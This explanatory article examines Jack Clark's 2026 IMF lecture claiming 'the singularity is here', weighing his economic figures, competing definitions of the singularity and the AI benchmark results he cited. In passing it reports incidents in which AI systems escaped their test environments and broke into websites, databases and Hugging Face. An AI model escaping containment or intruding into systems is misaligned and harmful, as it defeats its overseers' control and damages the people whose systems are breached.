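# Jack Clark's 2026 IMF lecture and its claim that "the singularity is here"

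## The lecture, the speaker and the argument

On October 17, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. His central claim was that "the singularity is here". Clark later defined the singularity in his newsletter (*Import AI 480*) as the period when science and technology progress faster than people can make sense of the results. He told his audience at the lecture that AI would speed up research of every kind, that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under certain assumptions, and that governments should begin to prepare.

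The annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank bring together finance ministers and central bank governors from their member countries. The IMF monitors the world's financial system and lends to countries in trouble; the World Bank finances development projects. The Atlantic Council's *Live updates from the IMF-World Bank Annual Meetings in Thailand* (2026), a live blog by a Washington think tank, listed AI, debt and geopolitical upheaval as the week's main topics. Officials hoped AI would lift growth at a time of high energy prices, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press. They also worried about job losses, countries falling behind, and a stock market crash if AI failed to raise productivity. Several hundred of these officials heard Clark speak.

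The lecture is named after Per Jacobsson, the Swedish economist who ran the IMF from 1956 until his death in 1963. Its speakers have mostly been central bankers, ministers and academic economists, so Clark, a technology executive, was an unusual choice. His whole lecture was about AI. The 2025 speaker, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam of Singapore, discussed jobs, the rivalry between the United States and China, and repairing the world trading system in *An Era of Possibility* (Shanmugaratnam, 2025). AI safety was his last topic, though he called governing AI "probably the most complex collective action challenge we have".

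Clark's argument uses a few terms that not all finance officials and technologists know. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Clark's examples were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score and compare AI models. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year.

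### The speaker

Clark came to AI as a reporter. He was born in Brighton, earned a degree in English literature and creative writing from the University of East Anglia in 2009, and wrote about data centers and supercomputers for the British technology site The Register before moving to Bloomberg in 2014. According to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, he spent two years at Bloomberg printing out AI research papers and plotting their results. He charted progress in computer vision, speech and video games, and noticed similar exponential curves in these largely unrelated fields. Much of the evidence in the Bangkok lecture likewise consists of benchmark scores that rise steeply in one field after another.

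In 2015 Clark interviewed Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and afterwards asked how he could work there. He joined in 2016, against his editor's advice, and became OpenAI's policy director. That year he also started *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research that he still writes, and in 2017 he helped found the AI Index, a Stanford University project that collects data on the field. He took part in OpenAI's 2019 decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. In December 2020 he left with Dario Amodei and five others to found Anthropic, which Amodei now leads. According to 财联社, Clark is its head of public benefit.

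### The argument

Clark (2026) published the prepared text of the lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon: Why Everyone Should Take AI Progress Seriously", in *Import AI 477* two days after he delivered it. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that nothing can escape once inside, and the singularity lies within it, so the title implies that the audience has already passed the point of no return. Clark focused on the benefits of fast progress and left most of the risks for later issues of the newsletter.

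1. **AI now does science at the frontier.** Clark's examples were long-open problems in mathematics, viruses and drug candidates that researchers designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely. He added benchmark results from mathematics, physics and general scholarship.
2. **Success at science shows creativity, and creativity will carry over to other fields.** Clark called creativity "one of the last frontiers of AI capability". A system that has it should do well in many domains, and AI research is one of them.
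3. **Ideas have been getting harder to find.** For half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers and got less progress from each.
4. **AI multiplies the number of researchers.** A human expert takes decades to train. Laboratories can start copies of an AI system at once, in any number that the available computers will run. The world's roughly 10 million scientists could then direct a billion "virtual scientists", or ten billion.
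5. **Growth could therefore be very large.** If AI models can complete a broad range of tasks on their own, and businesses adopt them quickly, US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030.
6. **Governments should build capacity and make rules.** They need laboratories, robots and electricity to turn discoveries into goods, and they need "unusual and serious rules" for the technology and the companies behind it.

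These steps need different kinds of support. Mathematicians, biologists and physicists can examine existing work to judge whether AI does frontier science. The step from science to other fields is an inference, which Clark presented as his own view. He took the claim about ideas from economists, who have measured it. The multiplication of researchers depends on having enough laboratories and ways to test drugs. Clark himself said the world has too few of both even for its current scientists, so a billion more could end up waiting for access to them.

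The argument is weakest where it connects the virtual scientists to the $44 trillion. Clark based the figure on assumptions about how many tasks AI can complete and how fast businesses adopt it, not on the number of researchers, although the order of the speech suggests that it measures what many new researchers would add to the economy. He linked the two by reasoning backwards from the figure, saying that growth on that scale would require new industries and inventions, and that automated research is the sort of thing that would supply them. This makes the two ideas compatible, but it does not derive the figure from the science, so someone could accept everything Clark said about discovery and still reject his number.

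Clark's advice to governments depends less on how fast the economy grows. One of his requests was for strict oversight of AI in biological research. A finance minister who expects ordinary growth may still want that, because a designed pathogen would be dangerous regardless of GDP growth in 2030.

### The prepared text and the press reports

Clark noted that he had ad-libbed some of the lecture, including remarks about his own responsibility, so the published text is not a transcript. The traceable differences are mostly small. For example, he wrote that the $44 trillion "sounds outlandish", while Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) quotes him as saying "very outlandish".

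财联社 reported several remarks by Clark that are not in the prepared text. He said that AI remained under human control, despite recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their test environments and broken into websites and databases. He acknowledged that AI was eliminating jobs in call centers and customer service while adding them in scientific research, and he called the number of jobs in wholly new industries a major unknown. It is unclear from the report whether he said this in the lecture or in discussion. A third record is the interview in *Bangkok* that Bhatt, editor-in-chief of the IMF's magazine *F&D*, conducted for the magazine on the sidelines of the meetings. Clark told her that companies should have a legal duty to be transparent about their safety and security practices, a more specific demand than any in the lecture.

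Some of the coverage got the economics wrong. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) stated that AI could "nearly double" US output, but gave the starting point as $30 trillion. Reuters put current output at just over $30 trillion, so a rise to $44 trillion would be an increase of at most 47 percent.

Even 47 percent is too much to attribute to AI, because the US economy would grow somewhat by 2030 in any case. Anthropic's economists measure AI's effect against the path they assume the economy would take without it. By their figures, as reported in Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*, GDP of $44.4 trillion in 2030 would be 32.4 percent above that path, which puts the path at about $33.5 trillion. AI would therefore account for about $11 trillion of a total rise of some $14 trillion. 财联社 reported in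 its headline that AI would raise US GDP by nearly 50 percent, which is roughly the total rise, including the growth expected without AI.

The $44 trillion figure comes from work that Anthropic published in September, five weeks before the lecture. The work consists of three scenarios, which calculate what would follow from stated assumptions and have no probabilities attached. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compared them. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent larger than it would be without AI in the "modest" scenario, 8.3 percent larger in the "substantial" one, and 32 percent larger in the most extreme one, which is the only one Clark told the IMF about. Some press coverage misdescribed the figure. Reuters wrote that an internal economic model was "forecasting" it, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* called the economists'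 model an "internal AI model", as if Claude had made the prediction.

Clark is partly to blame for the misreading. He began with a proper condition ("if you assume that..."), but then said the $44 trillion figure was "implicated by the technology continuing to get better". His own company attached a much stronger condition to it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that the extreme scenario would probably require both recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that do the research that produces more capable AI systems) and quick adoption across knowledge work. The technology could keep getting better for years without meeting either requirement. A listener who heard only Clark's sentence could fairly have taken $44 trillion to be the expected result of ordinary progress.

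### Clark's interest in the claim

In September 2026 *Forbes* put Clark on its list of the 400 richest Americans with an estimated $15.5 billion, as 字母榜 reported. Most of that fortune depends on what investors think Anthropic is worth. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, nine days after the lecture. Shortly beforehand, according to 财联社, the expected valuation in reports had fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. In August the company had been preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, all the spending it could in theory compete for, exceeded $30 trillion. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) noted that this was roughly the entire GDP of the United States. A market of that size makes sense only if AI comes to do a large part of the work that people now do for pay, which is much the same as what the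 extreme scenario assumes.

Fortune reported in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." (October 2026) that each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. That would leave Clark with about $3 billion of his $15.5 billion stake. The founders can give the shares away without losing their joint control over most shareholder votes, so the pledge reduces Clark's interest in the money more than his interest in the company's success.

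Clark's prepared text names Anthropic but does not mention his shares or the coming offering. He was more forthcoming about his responsibility. In his note to the published speech, he described himself as a narrator of what is happening in AI, one of the people causing it, and a translator between the communities involved, and wrote that he was trying "to be clear about my own culpability". He had gone further in May, when he told a podcast that he was scared of the technology he was building. These statements are some evidence of sincerity, since few executives tell central bankers that their own industry needs restraint. But they do not settle whether his financial interest shaped the argument, because investors can take a warning that a product may be dangerously powerful as a sign that it is powerful.

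Most of the evidence can be checked without trusting Clark. Physicists from around the world, not Anthropic, wrote the questions for the physics benchmark that he made the climax of his case, and a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, got the top score. The economic scenarios are public, and readers can change their assumptions with an interactive tool. Critics have already disputed the size of the growth without questioning anyone's motives. In an essay described in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the coming decade. They pointed out that an economy would have to grow by 16.6 percent every year to become ten times richer in 15 years.

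This reply works only for public evidence. Claims that outsiders can't check deserve less weight. For example, Clark said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, but his audience had only Anthropic's word for it and no way to tell how much of that code was worth writing.

Checking each item also does not deal with the problem of selection, because a speaker with an interest can say nothing false and still leave out what does not fit. Clark invited his listeners to pick any part of science, look for a test, and find "sudden and steep increases in capability, everywhere you look". In the issue of his newsletter just before the lecture, he had reported a benchmark of visual reasoning, with questions such as whether a bookcase in a photograph has room for more books. People scored 93.1 percent and the best AI model scored 53.6.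 Visual common sense is not a branch of science, so the result does not contradict what he said in Bangkok. But it is relevant to the next step in his argument, which depends on how far ability at science carries over to everything else, and the finance officials did not hear about it. Clark had published the result himself, which suggests that he was simplifying for an audience and not hiding anything.

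Clark's earlier views are also evidence against the idea that he simply says whatever serves his financial interest. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent a year from AI, compared with the 20 to 30 percent predicted by more excited forecasters, because the physical world is hard to change with digital technology. He was already a co-founder of Anthropic, so he had the same reason to predict high growth. In the extreme scenario he presented in Bangkok, annual growth reaches 15 percent.

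## What "the singularity" means and whether it has begun

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. The word came into discussions of technology through the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that they had talked about how technology kept accelerating, as if toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race" past which human life could not go on as before. Later writers gave the word at least four distinct meanings, and whether the singularity "is here" depends on which one Clark's listeners had in mind. Clark meant something much milder than runaway growth, which is how an economist could reasonably have understood him.

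### Machines that design better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

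Good considered the explosion unquestionable once the machine existed, but his argument has a gap. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, that successor designs one that is 5 percent better, the next improvement is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. An explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly, which Good's definition does not guarantee.

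Good's singularity has not begun, because it requires a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work, and people still beat the best model by about 40 points on the visual reasoning test that Clark reported just before the IMF lecture. Clark also treated machines that design their own successors as a future development. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 (*Import AI 458*), he predicted that AI systems would do this on their own by December 2028. Shortly before the IMF lecture in Bangkok, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement had become more likely in 2027 than in 2028. In the IMF lecture, he said only that AI "is contributing to its own development".

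### A point past which prediction fails

In Bangkok, Clark instead quoted Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge kept Good's idea of superhuman intelligence but said it might also arise from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He was mainly interested in how it would affect forecasting. People solve problems far faster than natural selection does because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge expected superhuman minds to outpace people in the same way, by so much that nobody could extrapolate from the past. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had noticed it first, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if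 this point came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge was explicit that fast progress alone is not a singularity. He thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas for Vinge the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. Without it, he wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That glut is close to what Clark means by the singularity, so Clark is quoting an essay in which Vinge describes something similar as the result if a singularity in Vinge's sense does not arrive. The match is not exact, because Vinge associated the glut with an eventual end of progress and Clark expects progress to speed up.

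A defender of Clark could answer that some machines are already superhuman in a limited way. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from a strong form that is different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. Clark's virtual scientists, many copies of one system working at computer speed, resemble the weak form, and AI may have reached it in mathematics.

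But Vinge's singularity also requires that forecasts stop working, and Clark does not act as if they have. At Oxford he gave dated predictions through the end of 2028, including a Nobel-winning discovery by people and an AI system in April 2027 and useful two-legged robots a year later. In Bangkok he gave a figure for US output in 2030, from an economic model that cannot produce a singularity. If people must already discard their models, they should discard that one too. People can keep making forecasts after forecasts have become worthless, so a run of wildly wrong predictions by well-informed people would be better evidence that forecasting has failed. Moving a date from 2028 to 2027 is too ordinary a revision to show this.

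Clark's description fits Vinge's account of the approach to the singularity better than Vinge's account of the singularity itself. Vinge expected that, before the singularity, automation would move into increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace faster.

### Infinite output in finite time

Economists have defined the term more exactly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguished two kinds of runaway growth. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

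At a constant 2 percent a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years and is about 2.7 times larger after 50. Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. It starts at 2 percent, reaches 4 percent when the economy has doubled, and 8 percent when it has doubled again. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25. With each further doubling the total gets closer to 50 years but never reaches it, so output grows without limit as year 50 approaches. If Y is output as a multiple of its starting level and t is time in years, then:

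dY/dt = 0.02 × Y², which gives Y = 1 / (1 − 0.02t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 50. The table compares this economy with one that grows at a constant rate and with a Type I economy whose growth rate doubles every 25 years. Each cell gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with the annual growth rate in parentheses.

| Year | Constant growth | Growth rate doubles every 25 years (Type I) | Growth rate proportional to output (Type II) |
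|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 2.1 (4%) | 2 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 4.3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |
| 45 | 2.5 (2%) | 6.0 (7%) | 10 (20%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 8.0 (8%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 8.7 (8%) | infinite |

In year 25 the two accelerating economies are almost the same size and growing at the same rate. A statistician with 25 years of data could hardly tell them apart, although only one is heading for infinity. A few years of faster growth, if AI brings them, would therefore not show that a singularity had begun.

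Aghion and his co-authors use a more general equation, in which the level of technology A grows according to dA/dt = A^(1+φ). The exponent φ (phi) describes whether existing knowledge makes further discoveries easier or harder. If φ is above zero, technology becomes infinite after 1/(φ × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. The example above has φ = 1 and g = 0.02. With φ = 0.1 and the same g, the singularity would be 500 years away. If φ is zero, the growth rate is constant, and if φ is below zero, the growth rate falls over time. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the equation also fills the gap in Good's argument if A stands for the capability of a machine that improves itself.

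The value of φ has to be estimated from data, and the evidence Clark cited in his lecture that ideas are getting harder to find suggests it is low or negative. AI might raise it. Ideas may be harder to find because researchers have more and more to learn before they can contribute, and a machine can absorb more than a person. But the easy discoveries may also be running out. In that case, according to Aghion and colleagues, AI would make researchers better at searching without changing what there is to find.

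Runaway growth and Good's intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. If machines did every task in research, more machines would produce more ideas, which would produce more machines, and output could become infinite without any machine deliberately redesigning itself. Under some assumptions machines would not even need to do every task. Aghion and his co-authors derived a singularity in which they do only half the tasks in production and half in research. (Charles Jones has since marked one step of the published proof as wrong, and credits the economist Philip Trammell with spotting the error and supplying a correct proof.)

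Conversely, a superintelligent machine might do little to raise output if production still depended on physical steps it could not improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Over the same period, power plants have become only modestly more efficient because the laws of thermodynamics limit them.

Infinite output is physically impossible, so a practical test needs a lower threshold. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) set it at growth of more than 20 percent a year. In his model, growth depends on how easily computers and software can replace labor. If they replace it easily enough, businesses spend a growing share of their money on the input that is improving fastest, and growth speeds up. In one simulation, computing capital improved by 10 percent every year and growth went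 "off the charts after about 70 years". This is a Type I explosion, since output is finite on every date. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, pointed out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. An economic singularity therefore does not require the faster science that Clark's lecture was about.

Nordhaus then looked for signs of such a process in US data, using six tests. Three came out negative:

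- Productivity growth was not accelerating. It had slowed to about 1 percent a year after 2000.
- The capital stock was not rising faster and faster relative to output.
- Industries outside information technology showed no hidden burst of productivity that official statistics might have missed.

A fourth test, of how easily capital replaces labor, was ambiguous. The remaining two were positive, because capital's share of income and the share of information technology and intellectual property in the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that Nordhaus put the threshold about a century or more away. His data end around 2015, and he published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. The result is therefore poor evidence about what AI will do in the 2030s, but anyone can repeat the tests with new data.

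By this definition, the singularity is not here. The US economy is growing at a small fraction of 20 percent a year, and even in Anthropic's most extreme scenario growth peaks at 15 percent. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* lists a permanent rise in the growth rate separately from both kinds of explosion. The Industrial Revolution brought such a rise, from almost no growth to a little over 2 percent a year. AI could have as large an effect without causing a singularity in the economists' sense.

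### Progress faster than understanding

At the end of a short story in issue 482 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark wrote that people may spend "tens or hundreds of times more time" understanding the year's AI-written mathematics papers than the machines spent generating them. This gap is central to his own definition of the singularity, in which progress outruns people's ability to "parse out and make sense of" it.

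This is the weakest of the four definitions, meaning it is the easiest to satisfy. It doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything, or any change in GDP. It is also weaker than what Clark told the IMF. In the lecture, he described a long-forecast future in which AI systems "drastically increase the pace of overall scientific and technical ...", and said it had now begun. A few sentences later, he said that the pace of science as a whole "will speed up" in the coming years. If the drastic increase is still to come, then so is the singularity he described on stage, and only the newsletter's version could already be true.

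Clark's claim may have been true for a long time. No living scientist has ever been able to follow more than a small fraction of what the world's journals publish. If "people" means any one person, progress outpaced understanding long before computers existed.

The best reply is that humanity used to understand its discoveries collectively. Number theorists could follow the latest number theory even if chemists could not, and the person who proved a theorem normally knew why it was true. AI has now produced results that nobody, including specialists, understood when they appeared. Some are proofs that computers have checked but mathematicians are still trying to understand.

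That is a real change, though not a completely new one. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. But they understood the strategy of their proof because they had devised it. In some of the new cases, the AI system supplied the central idea as well. Such results are curiosities, like aspirin, if they stay rare, and Clark's claim holds only if they arrive faster than people can absorb them.

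One could measure whether they do, although Clark has not proposed a way. The simplest approach is to track the backlog of results that people do not yet understand. If AI systems produce 100 important results a month and specialists understand 20, the backlog grows by 80 a month and Clark is right. If specialists can understand 120, the backlog shrinks and he is wrong, even if each result is astonishing. The time needed to understand a single result is not enough to decide this, because a proof that takes an hour to generate and a month to understand is no problem if only one comes along each year. The count would also have to exclude trivial results, since a computer in the 1950s could print correct multiplications faster than anyone could read them.

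In Clark's story in *Import AI 482*, set in 2033, experts whose job is to explain machine discoveries track the "time to human-understandable explanation". Researchers could measure this today by recording, for a sample of important AI results, when the system produced each one and when a specialist could first explain it to a colleague. Shorter times and a shrinking backlog of unexplained results would be evidence against Clark's claim.

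Such evidence could well turn up, because AI also helps people understand things. Clark told his Oxford audience that an AI system had read a few hundred papers for him and made 20 graphs of AI progress, some based on research he had never seen. He said this took minutes instead of the weeks he would have needed. If similar systems can explain a difficult proof to a mathematician, understanding may speed up along with discovery. The risk is that people accept an AI summary of an AI proof and stop checking whether they could reconstruct the argument themselves.

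For now, Clark's claim is plausible for parts of mathematics, where a result needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. But he made the claim about science and technology in general, and he has no comparable evidence of a growing backlog in chemistry or medicine. Experiments in those fields take time, which people can use to catch up.

### Others who have said it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar announcement in June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, sixteen months before Clark used the same image in the title of his lecture. But Altman described humanity as only "close to" building digital superintelligence, so Vinge's condition had not been met. He also stressed how ordinary life still was, noting that people still died of disease and most did not talk to AI all day. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*,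 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more to "gentle" than to "singularity", and accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that all would be well when the default was that it would not.

By July 2026 Altman had dropped the metaphor and told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) flatly rejected the claim. They noted that days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The episode is alarming, but it is weak evidence about whether the singularity has begun in any of the four senses. It is more relevant to Good's proviso that the machine be docile.

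Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more careful. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*, a May 2026 issue of an AI newsletter, quotes him as saying that people will look back and realize they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the singularity itself is still ahead. Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book did much to popularize the term, put it later still. According to Fortune (2026), he expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045.

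The number of prominent people using the word "singularity" adds little support to Clark's claim. They mean different things by it, and Altman, Hassabis and Clark all help run companies that sell AI. Vinge predicted in 1993 that the idea would become commonplace as the singularity approached, but influential people repeating an idea can have the same effect.

The newsletter Against Moloch contrasted Clark's outlook with that of Pope Leo, whose encyclical treats AI as an important but ultimately normal technology, apparently because he does not expect AI to match human abilities in general. Its author thought recent events fitted Clark's view better, but called the uncertainty "uncomfortably large".

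Clark might also have done better to make his claim without the word "singularity". He could have told the IMF that AI now produces some scientific results faster than people can understand them. That would have attracted much less attention, but it would have been easier to check and less likely to be confused with Vinge's claim or the economists'.

### "Early stages" and "is here"

In the introduction to the published lecture, Clark wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". On stage he said that it "has now begun" and then that it "is here". These statements are compatible if the singularity is a period, as it is in his definition, because a period is already here during its early stages. Vinge's singularity is a point, which has no early stages. Clark quoted Vinge immediately before saying "The singularity is here", so his listeners had good reason to think he meant a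 point they had already passed.

The title, "Inside the Event Horizon", encouraged the same reading. Nordhaus uses that image for the point where computer intelligence leaves "no room for human interventions". Clark cannot have meant this, because he ended by asking his audience to help write rules for AI and "to pace or otherwise control its development".

Clark has not explained the difference in wording, but the most likely reason is the audience. His newsletter's readers had followed the evidence week by week, whereas he had one speech to convince economists, bankers and policymakers to expect "significant, rapid change". His belief does not seem to have changed for the occasion. In May, months before the physics results he cited in October, he was already asking how to come to terms with "living through the singularity".

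Clark also made the bold claim outside the lecture. In *Import AI 480*, he used "we are in the singularity" as a heading and wrote "early stages" in the sentence below it. He seems to use the short form for headlines and to qualify it when he explains himself. The prepared text of the lecture does not include the words "early stages". The closest wording comes several minutes after "the singularity is here", when Clark says that 2026 has brought "the first signs that AI systems may be capable" of science at the frontier.

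## What test scores show about AI's scientific ability

Clark supported his claim about frontier science with scores on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects; FrontierMath; and TheoPhysEval, a set of theoretical physics problems. All three consist of questions that experts wrote and answered in advance. The scores have risen steeply. They are good evidence that AI models can answer very hard questions, but weaker evidence that models can do the scientific work needed before anyone has a question with a known answer.

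### Humanity's Last Exam

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Clark said the record in mid-October 2026 was 67.7 percent, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected the exam's 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The questions are short-answer or multiple-choice, and an AI model checks responses against the official answers.

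The starting score was low partly because the organizers looked for questions that existing models could not answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, includes guidance for reviewers to discard any exact-answer question that a model had got right. The 8 percent therefore does not measure how much the models of early 2025 knew, and they would have done better on a random sample of the questions specialists submitted. Models have since made real progress and can now answer most of the questions that earlier models got wrong, but they started from an artificially low score.

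The same filter tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong answers, and models can solve 60 percent of the sound ones. The filter removes 57 of the 95 sound questions but none of the faulty five, because a correct response does not match a wrong answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to about 12 percent (5 of 43). Reviewers could not reliably catch these errors, because their guidance did not require them to check any answer that would take more than five minutes to work out. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology.

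Experts have since tried to repair the test. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), specialists include a question only if they judge both the problem and its final answer correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) covers the exam's physics questions and five other physics benchmarks. Experts separated the models' mistakes from faulty grading and questions, and concluded that frontier models were close to the maximum on the leading tests. Errors in the answer key are therefore more likely to make 67.7 percent too low than too high.

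### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI built the FrontierMath test with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The answers are numbers or other exact mathematical objects, so a computer program can check them without anyone having to judge a proof. The best models solved 2 percent of the problems in November 2024 and, according to Clark, 94 percent by October 2026. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

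When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI estimated that about one in 20 of its problems needed correcting. If errors remained at that rate, a perfect mathematician would score about 95 percent, so 94 percent could be effectively the maximum score. Even if fewer errors remain, FrontierMath can no longer show which leading model is better.

FrontierMath also had a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which Epoch AI did not disclose at launch. This matters less because AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, and nobody could have leaked the solutions to those.

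### TheoPhysEval

Clark's last piece of evidence was TheoPhysEval, which had come out days before the lecture. It began when Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the model got it wrong but did better than he expected. Raju and his colleagues then asked other physicists for problems of the same kind.

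*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 50 problems in areas from fluid flow to quantum field theory. Each had to be relevant to current research, with an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some came from contributors' private notes. More often, a contributor took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it enough that the published answer was no help. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day without AI.

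One problem concerns the Page time of a black hole, roughly the moment when its radiation starts to carry information about what fell in. An earlier paper calculated it in five-dimensional spacetime, and a solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care at points where they break down. Raju, who co-wrote the earlier paper, needed about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

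Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that the results are new but the methods are known. They asked for numerical answers to avoid judging algebra. Where the natural answer was a formula, they supplied values to put into it. They ran each model once with web search and once without, and gave no human hints in either run.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
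|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

A gap of three problems could be chance, since there was only one run of each kind. Most models did about as well without the web, although many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. It missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depended on a play on the terms in the question.

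Before Astra's score rose to 49, the initial evaluation put it in the "late eighties", or about 44 problems out of 50, according to a post by Raju that Clark read to his audience. The organizers showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The organizers went back to the experts, who in several cases found subtle errors in their own calculations. One of them, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that he now runs one of his old papers through Astra each day and gets comments on nearly all of them.

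Changing an answer key after seeing a model's answers can inflate its score. The organizers rechecked the problems Astra seemed to have failed, which could only raise its score. They had less reason to recheck the 44 or so it seemed to have solved. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake on one of those, the problem would still count as solved.

Such a coincidence is unlikely when the answers are hard-to-guess numbers and the expert and the model worked independently. But some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, so an expert could have inherited an error from a model similar to the one being tested. For the same reason, Chandra and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some answers leaked. Clark was too confident when he told the IMF that an AI "could never have possibly read the answer" to these problems.

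The corrections are still credible. Astra gave its answers before it saw the experts' solutions, and it kept them when the organizers asked where it had gone wrong. The experts themselves decided whether to correct their solutions, and they had no obvious reason to want to be wrong. They found specific errors rather than simply deferring to the model, and their corrected calculations agreed with Astra's answers. A stricter procedure would give the disputed problems, mixed with some undisputed ones, to physicists who had seen neither answer.

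The organizers were also lenient on two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and accepted the models' choices. But none of this changes the main result much. Without any of the corrections in its favor, Astra would still score nearly 90 percent on problems that take experts a day.

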